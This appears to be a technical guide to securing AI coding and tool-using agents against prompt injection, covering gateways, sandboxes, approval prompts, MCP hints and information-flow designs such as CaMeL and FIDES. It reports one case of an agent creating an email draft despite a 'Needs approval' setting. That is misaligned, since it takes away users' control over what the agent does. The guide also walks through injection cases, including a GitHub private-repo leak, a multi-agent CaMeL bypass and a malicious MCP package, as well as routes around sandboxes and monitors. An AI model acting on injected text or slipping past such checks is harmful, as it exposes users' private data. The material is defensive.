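| Full arguments | Which repositories the agent read, and what it wrote in the pull request |
| Result, or its hash | Which issue contained the attacker's text |
| Rule applied and any approval | Why the gateway let the calls through, and whether the user had approved them |

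A hash takes up little space and doesn't reproduce private text, but it can only confirm that a copy found elsewhere matches the original. If the attacker had deleted the issue after the leak, an investigator would have needed the full result to see how the attack worked.

A gateway's log normally leaves out the conversation between the user and the agent. It would show that the agent opened a pull request, but not whether the user had asked for one, so the company also needs the host's transcript. Red Hat recommends that MCP servers be able to send their own logs to a central service. Copies there can survive even if someone later takes over the server.

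These records may not show what a program does outside its tool calls. King and colleagues therefore also recorded system calls, the requests through which programs open files and connect to networks. Detectors that used both kinds of evidence generally did better than those that used one. But the standard rules of Falco, a popular monitoring tool, were useless in this test because they raised an alarm in every session, harmless or not. The rules flag starting a command shell or reading certain system files, and the agent did both during normal work.

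### One point that sees everything

To inspect calls and results, a gateway has to read employees' mail, source code and customer records unencrypted. A complete log keeps copies of all this, including any passwords an agent came across. Administrators may be able to read what colleagues asked an agent about their health or their manager. A company can reduce the exposure by deleting full results after a few weeks, keeping the hashes for longer and recording who opens the log. However, deleting results sooner leaves less evidence for leaks discovered late.

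An attacker who breaks into the gateway may get both this data and the credentials for every connected server. Gateways have flaws like any other software. OX Security listed LiteLLM, one of the seven products in *GatewayBench*, among the products affected by the command-execution problem. The NSA warned in May 2026 that MCP-aware security proxies "remain limited and are still maturing", and advised caution in using them, especially with sensitive data. The headers introduced two months later make it easier to sort traffic but not to judge what a call contains.

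Companies that rely on an outside provider's gateway share these risks with its other customers. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 remote servers and found 65 of them on Cloudflare's network. Fifty-six belonged to Smithery, a hosting service that handles logins for its customers' servers centrally. The data dates from June 2025 and probably overstates the concentration, because 150 of the 179 addresses Sohail tried came from Smithery's own directory.

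Central logins kept both strangers and scanners out of Smithery's servers. Across the whole sample, 63 of the 76 servers required a credential to show their tools. A gateway's operator would therefore need access to such a server before checking whether its tool descriptions were safe.

A company also has to decide what happens when its gateway fails. It can let calls through unchecked, which gives an attacker a reason to overload the gateway, or it can block them all. Blocking is safer for private data, but even a gateway that works 99.9% of the time would then leave every agent without its tools for almost nine hours a year.

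## Sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. A local tool server can also open files and contact websites from its own code, and so can any command the agent runs. Programs can do these things only through the operating system, which can block them. A sandbox is a set of such limits on a program. An injected instruction can change what the agent runs, but the limits still apply.

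### What the operating system can restrict

A sandbox can limit which files a program reads or changes, which other programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. The NSA recommends isolating every MCP tool this way and denying each server any files or internal networks it doesn't need. Developers can build a sandbox from ordinary techniques:

| Technique | What it does |
|---|---|
| Container | Gives a program its own view of the file system and network, but shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system |
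| Virtual machine | Runs a complete second operating system with its own kernel, which separates programs best but starts slowly and uses more memory |
| System-call filter, such as seccomp on Linux | Blocks chosen kinds of request from a program to the kernel |
| Access rules, such as Landlock or AppArmor on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS | Limit the files and other resources a program can use |
| Filtering proxy, such as Squid | Passes on connections only to permitted addresses |

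Sandboxes usually set separate limits on reading and changing files. A coding agent can typically change files only in its project folder but can read many files outside it.

Limits on programs tend to be looser, because coding agents need compilers, interpreters and scripts. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the sandbox for Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents automatically on code repositories. The agent can use the programs installed on its machine but can't change them, and empty folders hide selected parts of the disk. In Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the limits also apply to any program a sandboxed command starts.

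A sandboxed program might still get a program outside the sandbox to act for it. For example, Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control channel effectively gives access to the whole computer.

Egress control limits which outside addresses a program can contact. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a private network space whose only way out is a proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy can't connect to the outside. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and compares the name of each requested host, such as `example.com`, with a list.

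The proxy may also have to check which numeric address a domain name leads to, because the domain's owner chooses that address. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can refuse names that lead to private addresses, which might belong to a company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that the address can change after the check, so some risk remains.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

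If a sandbox limits file access but not outgoing connections, an injected instruction can lead the agent to read private data and send it anywhere. Hiding folders that contain passwords helps, but the agent has to read the project it is working on, so the project's source code can still leak. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any sandbox with outgoing access can leak data the agent can read.

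If a sandbox limits network connections but not file access, a program inside it can't contact the attacker directly. But it may be able to change a file that later runs outside the sandbox, such as a script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The altered script would then have the user's full access, including to the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* therefore treats both limits as essential.

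The project folder can contain a list of the project's MCP servers. A sandboxed command that could edit this list could add a server that runs outside the sandbox, so Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing it. Users can't make an exception for the list without turning off all the file limits. Codex similarly protects its own settings folder and the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its settings and history.

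### Keeping credentials outside

Agents often need to log in to other services, for instance to download a private package. If the access key is inside the sandbox, any program there may be able to read it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that this is true even if the key comes from a secure store and enters the sandbox only when needed. A stolen key may also work from another computer after the agent has stopped.

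A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the real key, while the sandboxed program gets a placeholder to use in its requests. When a request goes to an approved address, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. A stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere.

GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* explains that Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot, automatically replaces Git credentials with placeholders when its sandbox is on. A proxy supplies the real credential only for the original host and repository path. Claude Code also offers placeholders, but users have to list the credentials they want to protect. By default, its sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain access keys.

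OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts. The agent can therefore use private packages that the setup downloaded, but it can't use those secrets to log in to a service during a task. GitHub's Agentic Workflows put the agent in one container and keep the credentials for tool servers and the model provider in two others.

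Placeholders protect the key but don't stop an agent from misusing the access it provides. If an agent follows an injected instruction to delete a file on an approved service, the proxy will log the agent in as usual. A proxy can prevent some misuse if it has rules specific to the service. In the cloud version of Claude Code, for example, a proxy checks that the agent is sending code changes only to the permitted branch, or line of development, before attaching the GitHub credential.

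### What current products allow by default

The vendors' documentation from 2025 and 2026 shows large differences in the starting settings.

| Product | Sandbox or firewall at the start | Outgoing connections when it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Off | No addresses permitted in advance; a new one normally needs approval |
| Codex on the user's computer | On | Off for commands |
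| Codex in the cloud | On | Available during setup, then off |
| Copilot app on the user's computer | Off | Internet and local network both permitted |
| Copilot cloud agent | On | GitHub and a recommended list of other hosts |

On the user's computer, all three products normally let a sandboxed command change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder or other places the user has approved. Network defaults vary more. A developer who turns on Copilot's sandbox and changes nothing else gets limits on files but not on internet connections. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns about this default and tells users how to check which limits are in force.

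Turning off the network for commands doesn't necessarily turn it off for the agent's other tools. Codex, for example, can still search the web through a separate tool, which by default returns results from OpenAI's stored copies of pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to hostile text on live pages, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

Some of these features are new. On 2 June, GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of Copilot's local and cloud sandboxes. In late 2026, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* still described sandboxing in the code editor VS Code as a preview on macOS and Linux, and as experimental on Windows.

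Products also differ in what they do if the sandbox can't start. Claude Code's default is then to run commands without it, and on Windows it has no sandbox unless the user installs a Linux environment. The Copilot app refuses to run the command. Refusing is safer, but it stops work on a computer that lacks the necessary software.

Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84% in internal use. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland reported in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often with a sandbox. The two companies may not have counted the same events, so the figures may not be directly comparable.

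Neither figure measures how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Part of the reduction follows from the design, because Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking. Whether that is safe depends on how tight the limits are. One clear advantage of a sandbox over permission prompts is that it still restricts commands when the user has chosen to approve everything automatically.

### Tool servers outside the sandbox

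A product's sandbox may not cover MCP servers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands, and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. To sandbox them too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program from Anthropic. Copilot CLI's sandbox, once turned on, covers local MCP servers by default, but GitHub notes that the firewall for Copilot's cloud agent doesn't cover any MCP servers.

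A malicious server may still steal the data it handles even when it runs in a sandbox. The altered `postmark-mcp` package needed access to Postmark's email service to work. Limits on file access could have kept it away from the user's documents, but it presumably sent the hidden copies of emails through that same service.

The user's sandbox doesn't cover a remote server and, as with Claude, the connection to that server may not start from the user's side. On OpenAI's platform for building agents, OpenAI's own service connects to remote MCP servers, while the agent's code runs in an environment the customer controls. Blocking all but a few addresses in that environment therefore doesn't block any remote servers. The customer has to restrict them in the agent's settings or through a gateway.

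### An agent that can run any command

MCP lets a server's author attach hints to a tool, for instance that it only reads data or doesn't contact the outside world. The MCP maintainers warn that a malicious server can give false hints, so a guarantee that a tool can't leak data has to come from network controls or sandboxing. They describe an agent with unrestricted shell access as "one injected instruction away from exfiltration".

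If the command tool in the calendar case had been in a sandbox with no permitted addresses, the proxy would have blocked the download of the attacker's program. If the agent had instead written a harmful program itself, that program could have read any files the sandbox allowed but could not have sent them to the attacker. It could still have deleted the user's work in the project folder.

This protection works only if the sandbox covers the command tool and the agent has no other way to send data out, such as a mail server outside the sandbox. In the calendar case, the tool was an extension to Claude Desktop, so a sandbox like Claude Code's, which covers only the host's own shell commands, would not have covered it.

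### Why an address list would not have stopped the GitHub leak

Every step of the GitHub leak took place on GitHub. The user's task required access to that service, so any list of permitted connections that allowed the task would also have allowed the leak. Restricting file access on the user's computer would not have helped either, because the private repositories were on GitHub's servers.

Some firewalls, such as the one for Copilot's cloud agent, can allow a particular path on a website instead of the whole site. Such a rule could in principle let an agent reach one repository but not another. A proxy that checks only the hostname, as Claude Code's does by default, can't apply it. Copilot's firewall couldn't have applied it to this leak either, because the agent reached GitHub through an MCP server.

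GitHub's Agentic Workflows add a separate check on what the agent publishes. The agent can read from GitHub but only propose changes. After it finishes, ordinary software checks whether the workflow allows each kind of change and whether there are too many, for example more than three pull requests. The software also removes secrets and can strip web addresses.

A workflow that didn't allow pull requests would have stopped the third step of the leak. If it allowed even one, the data would probably have got through, because scans for secrets tend to miss personal details.

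### What an address rule can't distinguish

An address rule checks where a connection goes, but not whose account receives the data, who will read it or what it means.

| What the rule can't see | Ordinary use | Leak to the same address |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The agent saves a file to the company's online storage | The agent saves the file to an outsider's account with the same provider |
| Recipient | The agent emails a report to a colleague | The agent emails the report to a stranger |
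| Meaning | The agent publishes a bug fix | The agent publishes a salary |

Researchers have demonstrated several leaks in which an agent sent private data out through a service that its network rules allowed. Microsoft also warns that access to an allowed service can let an agent make changes as well as read data. A company that allows an address still needs logins with limited permissions for that service, or a gateway that inspects what the agent sends.

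The destination can also be uncertain. Claude Code's proxy normally relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the connection. Anthropic warns that a program might exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check the destination more thoroughly, but it reduces privacy as much as a gateway does.

A sandbox doesn't stop the host from sending the user's prompts, and any files the model reads, to the company that runs the model. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* therefore cautions that sandboxing doesn't guarantee that data will stay on the user's machine.

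### Broken tasks and growing lists

Sandboxes can interrupt legitimate work because ordinary programs often need more access than a developer expects. Betts and colleagues found that even basic tests and builds could require unexpected privileges. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work, and most database programs can't connect because they ignore the proxy. During Cursor's tests, agents kept retrying blocked commands unchanged. They recovered much better after the developers changed the error messages to show which limit had caused the failure.

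When a sandbox stops a task from working, people often make an exception to it. A Claude Code user can exempt Docker commands from the sandbox, but those commands then run with the user's full access. By default, Claude can also propose rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox, and under some permission settings the command runs without the user being asked. An organisation can turn off these retries, but some tasks will then fail until someone changes the rules.

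Lists of permitted addresses also tend to grow. Each failed task gives someone a reason to add an address, but unnecessary entries rarely cause visible problems that would prompt anyone to remove them. In Claude Code, a user who chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" permits an address in future sessions too. The recommended list for Copilot's cloud agent already includes package registries for 12 programming languages, along with sources of operating-system software and containers. By default, repository administrators can add more.

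Codex accepts `*` as an allowlist entry, which permits every public address that another rule doesn't block. OpenAI advises treating this as broad network access and using narrower rules where possible.

A company can slow this growth by controlling the list centrally. Claude Code has a setting that ignores addresses added by individual developers, and a company's device-level rules for Copilot can only narrow a user's list. OpenAI permits expected destinations when its own staff use Codex, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Someone then has to judge whether each unfamiliar address is safe, often knowing little more than its name and the command that requested it.

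## Approval prompts and rules on the flow of data

An approval prompt for a tool call, like one for an unfamiliar address, shows little of what the approver needs to know. Hosts still rely heavily on approval because a person may recognise that a permitted call is wrong for the task. Software can also track what an agent has read and limit what it does next, without depending on anyone's attention.

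### What an approval prompt shows

Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also advises hosts to show which tools the model can use, and to display a call's inputs before sending them, so that the user can notice any private data they contain.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask for permission with no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files, and judged that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script may contain any code.

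An approval prompt that displays every input can still omit where the data came from. In the GitHub leak, such a prompt could have shown the full text of the pull request and the name of the public repository, but not that the text came from a private one.

Permanent approvals create another gap because "Always Allow" usually covers a tool whatever its inputs (Li, Khabra et al., 2026, *Options, Not Clicks*). In the paper's example, a user lets an agent search a sales folder for prices, and the same permission later lets it search the whole home directory. Some hosts can limit such a permission to one project. The agent must then ask before using the tool in other projects, but the limit doesn't restrict which files the tool can reach.

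Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only in the current folder. It prompts the user again when a call goes beyond what they have approved. In a test on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permissions. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. Fifteen of the 16 people who tried it preferred it to ordinary prompts. The design assumes that tool servers are trustworthy, so it doesn't address a server that misrepresents what a call does.

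Approval settings can also give users less control than they appear to. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents. With Claude's email tool set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every such action, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking.

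### How often people catch a dangerous call

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A controlled study gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

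The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing the prompts. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because nearly all of them are harmless.

Suppose the owner in the GitHub leak had seen one prompt before the agent read the private repositories and another before it wrote the pull request. If the owner had a 13.6% chance of refusing each, and the two decisions were independent, the chance of stopping the leak would have been

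1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

At the 5% rate it would have been about 10%. Both figures may be too high, because the study's command was clearly dangerous, while developers routinely approve calls like those in the leak.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned approval prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work. Software that learns a user's preferences from their clicks could therefore learn to approve tool calls the user never read.

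People seem to examine plans more carefully than individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though some plan rejections are surely about quality rather than safety. Approving one plan instead of 50 calls would reduce fatigue, but it protects the user only if software then stops the agent from departing from the plan.

### Letting a model review the calls

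Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model reviews each call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps.

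Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. The safety company Apollo Research tested it separately on synthetic attacks, and it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode, so this result shows little about how well auto mode stops injections.

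The reviewer now also considers whether a code change is going to a public or a private repository, which an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show, so it might have blocked the third step of the GitHub leak. But it is still a model making a judgement, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### MCP's four behaviour hints

A host can limit approval prompts to risky calls if it has information about what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server describe a tool with four yes-or-no hints called annotations. The protocol's maintainers chose cautious defaults for tools without them.

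| Hint | What "yes" means | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | No | Skip the prompt if the answer is yes |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may delete or overwrite something | Yes | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | Retry a failed call if the answer is yes |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | Yes | Treat its results as untrusted |

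The defaults protect users only if hosts apply them, and the maintainers found that some hosts apply them more strictly than others. Many servers provide no hints.

When the maintainers designed the hints, Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a hostile server can send false ones.

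Hints can mislead even when they are accurate. A tool that reads a private repository is correctly marked read-only, so a host that skips prompts for read-only tools would have let the agent in the GitHub leak complete the second step, reading the private repository, without the user noticing. A tool that fetches web pages may also count as read-only, even though the address it requests can carry private data out.

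The maintainers point out that a tool's risk depends on the agent's other tools, and a hint on one tool can't describe that dependence. They suggest using hints as one input to rules about the whole session, such as a rule that blocks tools that reach outside parties once the agent has read private data. In 2026, five proposals for new or related hints were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for hints that describe how trustworthy and how sensitive data is.

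### Rules that depend on what the agent has read

A host or gateway can apply such a rule by keeping two marks for each session. It marks the session untrusted when the agent reads something an outsider could have written, and private when the agent reads something that outsiders may not see. Before any call that outsiders could observe, it checks both marks. One possible rule for writing to a public repository is:

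| What the agent has read so far | Write to the public repository |
|---|---|
| Only trusted, public text | Allowed |
| Private data, but no outside text | Allowed, or needs approval if the company also wants to catch accidental leaks |
| Outside text, but no private data | Needs approval |
| Outside text and private data, in either order | Blocked |

In the GitHub leak, the agent first read a stranger's issue, so the host would have marked the session untrusted. Opening the private repositories would have added the private mark. The host would then have blocked the pull request, keeping the data private. Like a gateway's other fixed rules, this one doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the issue.

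The rule has to cover every way data can leave, including web requests and automatic image loading. The marks also have to last as long as the text can influence the agent. If the host summarizes a long conversation, the summary needs the same marks. So does a file that the agent saves in one session and reads in another.

The same rule blocks some ordinary work. A developer may ask an agent to read a public bug report, find the cause in a private repository and publish the fix. This task combines outside text, private data and a public write, just as the attack does.

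Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft measured this cost in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), using AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. They gave an ordinary agent a session label and blocked calls that broke their rules. With GPT-4o, the rules stopped all 152 attacks that had actually succeeded without them. But the average share of tasks completed across AgentDojo's four environments fell from 84% to 42%. Completion fell furthest on Slack tasks, from 93% to 20%.

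### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in any session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

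The rule covers more than the lethal trifecta because property C includes changing things. An agent that can delete a company's files but can't send them anywhere still has property C.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A research assistant that browses the web (A and C) runs in a browser without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to live systems (B and C) reads only material from trusted authors. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's personal details (A and B), so it asks for confirmation before booking anything and doesn't visit web addresses it has made up.

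An agent can also change pairs during a session. It might first browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval, but warns that a user may approve an action without checking it. The research assistant and the travel assistant both satisfy the rule, but software keeps the first away from private data, while only an attentive user can stop the second from making a bad booking. If people refuse as few dangerous calls as Anthropic's testers did, the travel assistant is much less safe than the research assistant.

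### Six design patterns

A stricter approach is to build the agent so that outside text can't determine its actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

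| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Text in the results has no effect on the model |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the inputs to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
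| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads outside text | Change values that the first model passes on without seeing them |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

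Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Under the plan-then-execute pattern, the assistant decides in advance to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can change the contents of the email.

Such rules make an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents limited to certain kinds of task. This suits a customer service bot better than a chat app to which users can add any server.

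### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies the code-then-execute pattern to a wide range of tasks. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A "privileged" model reads the request and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
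2. A special interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees it.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is already known and trusted, it sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

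Willison had proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, but without the last two steps. In his version, an email could trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address, and the privileged model would send the message there without seeing the address.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a tool call to the program. In the GitHub case, the user asked only to look at the open issues on a public repository. A program for that request would fetch the issues and summarise them. It wouldn't need to open a private repository, so the attack would have ended before the second step.

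*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's data policies can block an email that a sandbox would let through, because the policies depend on where the email's contents came from.

The design works poorly when the right steps depend on text the agent hasn't read yet. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the issues request, the privileged model can't write the whole program in advance. The model also needs the format of each tool's results, so developers may have to document it for every tool.

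The best recent measurements come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Each model faced 949 attacks in each set-up, using a version of AgentDojo adapted for these systems. An average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, ranging from none against GPT-5.5 to 36.1% against GPT-4.1. Using CaMeL on every agent reduced the average to 0.2%.

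CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance and other professional tasks, it reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss may shrink further as models improve, but these two models also resist ordinary injections well without CaMeL, so they gain less from it.

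### How the guarantee failed between agents

The attacks that remained in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test exploited the point where one agent instructs another. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent the messages. An attacker had placed an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent correctly treated it as data but included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent took the whole request as coming from its user, so it also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

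All three agents ran CaMeL, and none broke its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by blocking any text derived from a tool's result from entering the instruction channel. No attack then succeeded against any of the five models. The fix reduced the share of tasks completed by about another 3 percentage points. The same weakness could arise with MCP if a tool server runs its own agent, since the server would receive instructions and data mixed together in an ordinary tool call.

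### FIDES tracks labels

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose its next step as it goes along. It avoids much of the cost of marking the whole session by labelling each piece of data separately:

1. When a tool returns data, FIDES labels each part as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.
2. If a part would make the session less trusted, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a reference, such as the name of a variable.
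3. The planning model can pass the reference to another tool, or ask an isolated model to summarise the hidden text. The summary keeps the text's labels.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the company's rules.

When FIDES combines two pieces of data, a and b, the result x is untrusted if either of them is. Only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

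If R is the set of people who could see what a tool sends, FIDES allows the call only if

R ⊆ readers(x)

which means that every recipient must be a permitted reader.

In the GitHub leak, x was text from private repositories that only the owner and any collaborators could read. R was everyone on the internet, because the pull request was public. The check would have blocked the third step even if nobody had planted an instruction, so it also catches accidental leaks. Unlike a scan for private data, FIDES doesn't have to detect that a piece of text is a salary, because the label records where the text came from.

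The table compares the average share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them.

| Environment | No rules | Label on the whole session | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES with its rules also stopped every attack. Without the rules, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding data from the planning model was not enough. On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an agent with a session label when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more with the reasoning model o1, which made better use of the references. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES with o1 completed only 6.3 points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, but they measured this with the rules off, so the figure understates how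 many tasks a protected system fails to complete.

Some tasks fail by design because the rules don't let an untrusted file trigger a payment. For example, a banking task may require the agent to read a bill and pay it. Someone has to approve the payment or decide that bills from that source are trustworthy.

### Follow-ups and use in products

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every click, but in this system the planning model has to plan in advance for everything that might appear. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models that ran without this protection.

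*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a system that enforces its rules on the code an agent writes. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL without splitting the agent into a planner and an executor. PRUDENTIA, a follow-up to FIDES from Microsoft, lets users override its default rules, but Michael and Roesner note that this depends on frequent prompts.

Commercial agents have adopted little of the research on permission systems. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems, of which 11 based their rules on formal methods, 12 enforced them without leaving the decision to a model and 12 tried to reduce the work for users. None fully achieved all three. The five commercial agents they tested in May and June 2026 mostly let users choose between frequent approval prompts and a model that reviews the tool calls. Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect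 these products' internal rules, so they may have missed some protections.

Writing the rules is one obstacle. Willison, who considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies. If the rules are too strict, the system asks for approval more often, which brings back the fatigue it was supposed to avoid.

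### What the guarantees depend on

A guarantee about labelled data holds only if the labels are correct. In their test, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels matched the attacks in advance. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. For confidentiality, the researchers assumed that an email's sender and recipients were its permitted readers, though someone may have shared it more widely. Confidentiality labels are easier to get right on GitHub, which already records who can open each repository.

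Both designs also depend on tool descriptions being trustworthy. CaMeL's privileged model reads them before writing its program, and Costa and colleagues exclude hostile descriptions from the attacks they consider. A poisoned description from an uncontrolled server could therefore influence the plan. Companies still need lists of approved servers and fingerprints of tool descriptions to keep such text away from the planning model.

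An agent's choices can leak small amounts of information. FIDES prevents private text from flowing directly to an outsider, but someone who sees which calls the agent makes may still learn something. For example, the links that Claude followed spelled out a user's details. A single yes-or-no decision reveals at most one bit, but fourteen such decisions can distinguish 2¹⁴ (16,384) possibilities, enough to identify a four-digit code.

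An attacker may also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead their agent to an attacker's website. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent was following its plan correctly, but it was acting on false information about the screen.

These systems also don't check whether an answer is true. In FIDES, a hostile email can still make the isolated model return an empty summary, even though it can't make the agent forward the mailbox. In one of TACIT's tests, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but also quoted reviews in which an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack, but the agent had broken no rule because the user was allowed to read public reviews.
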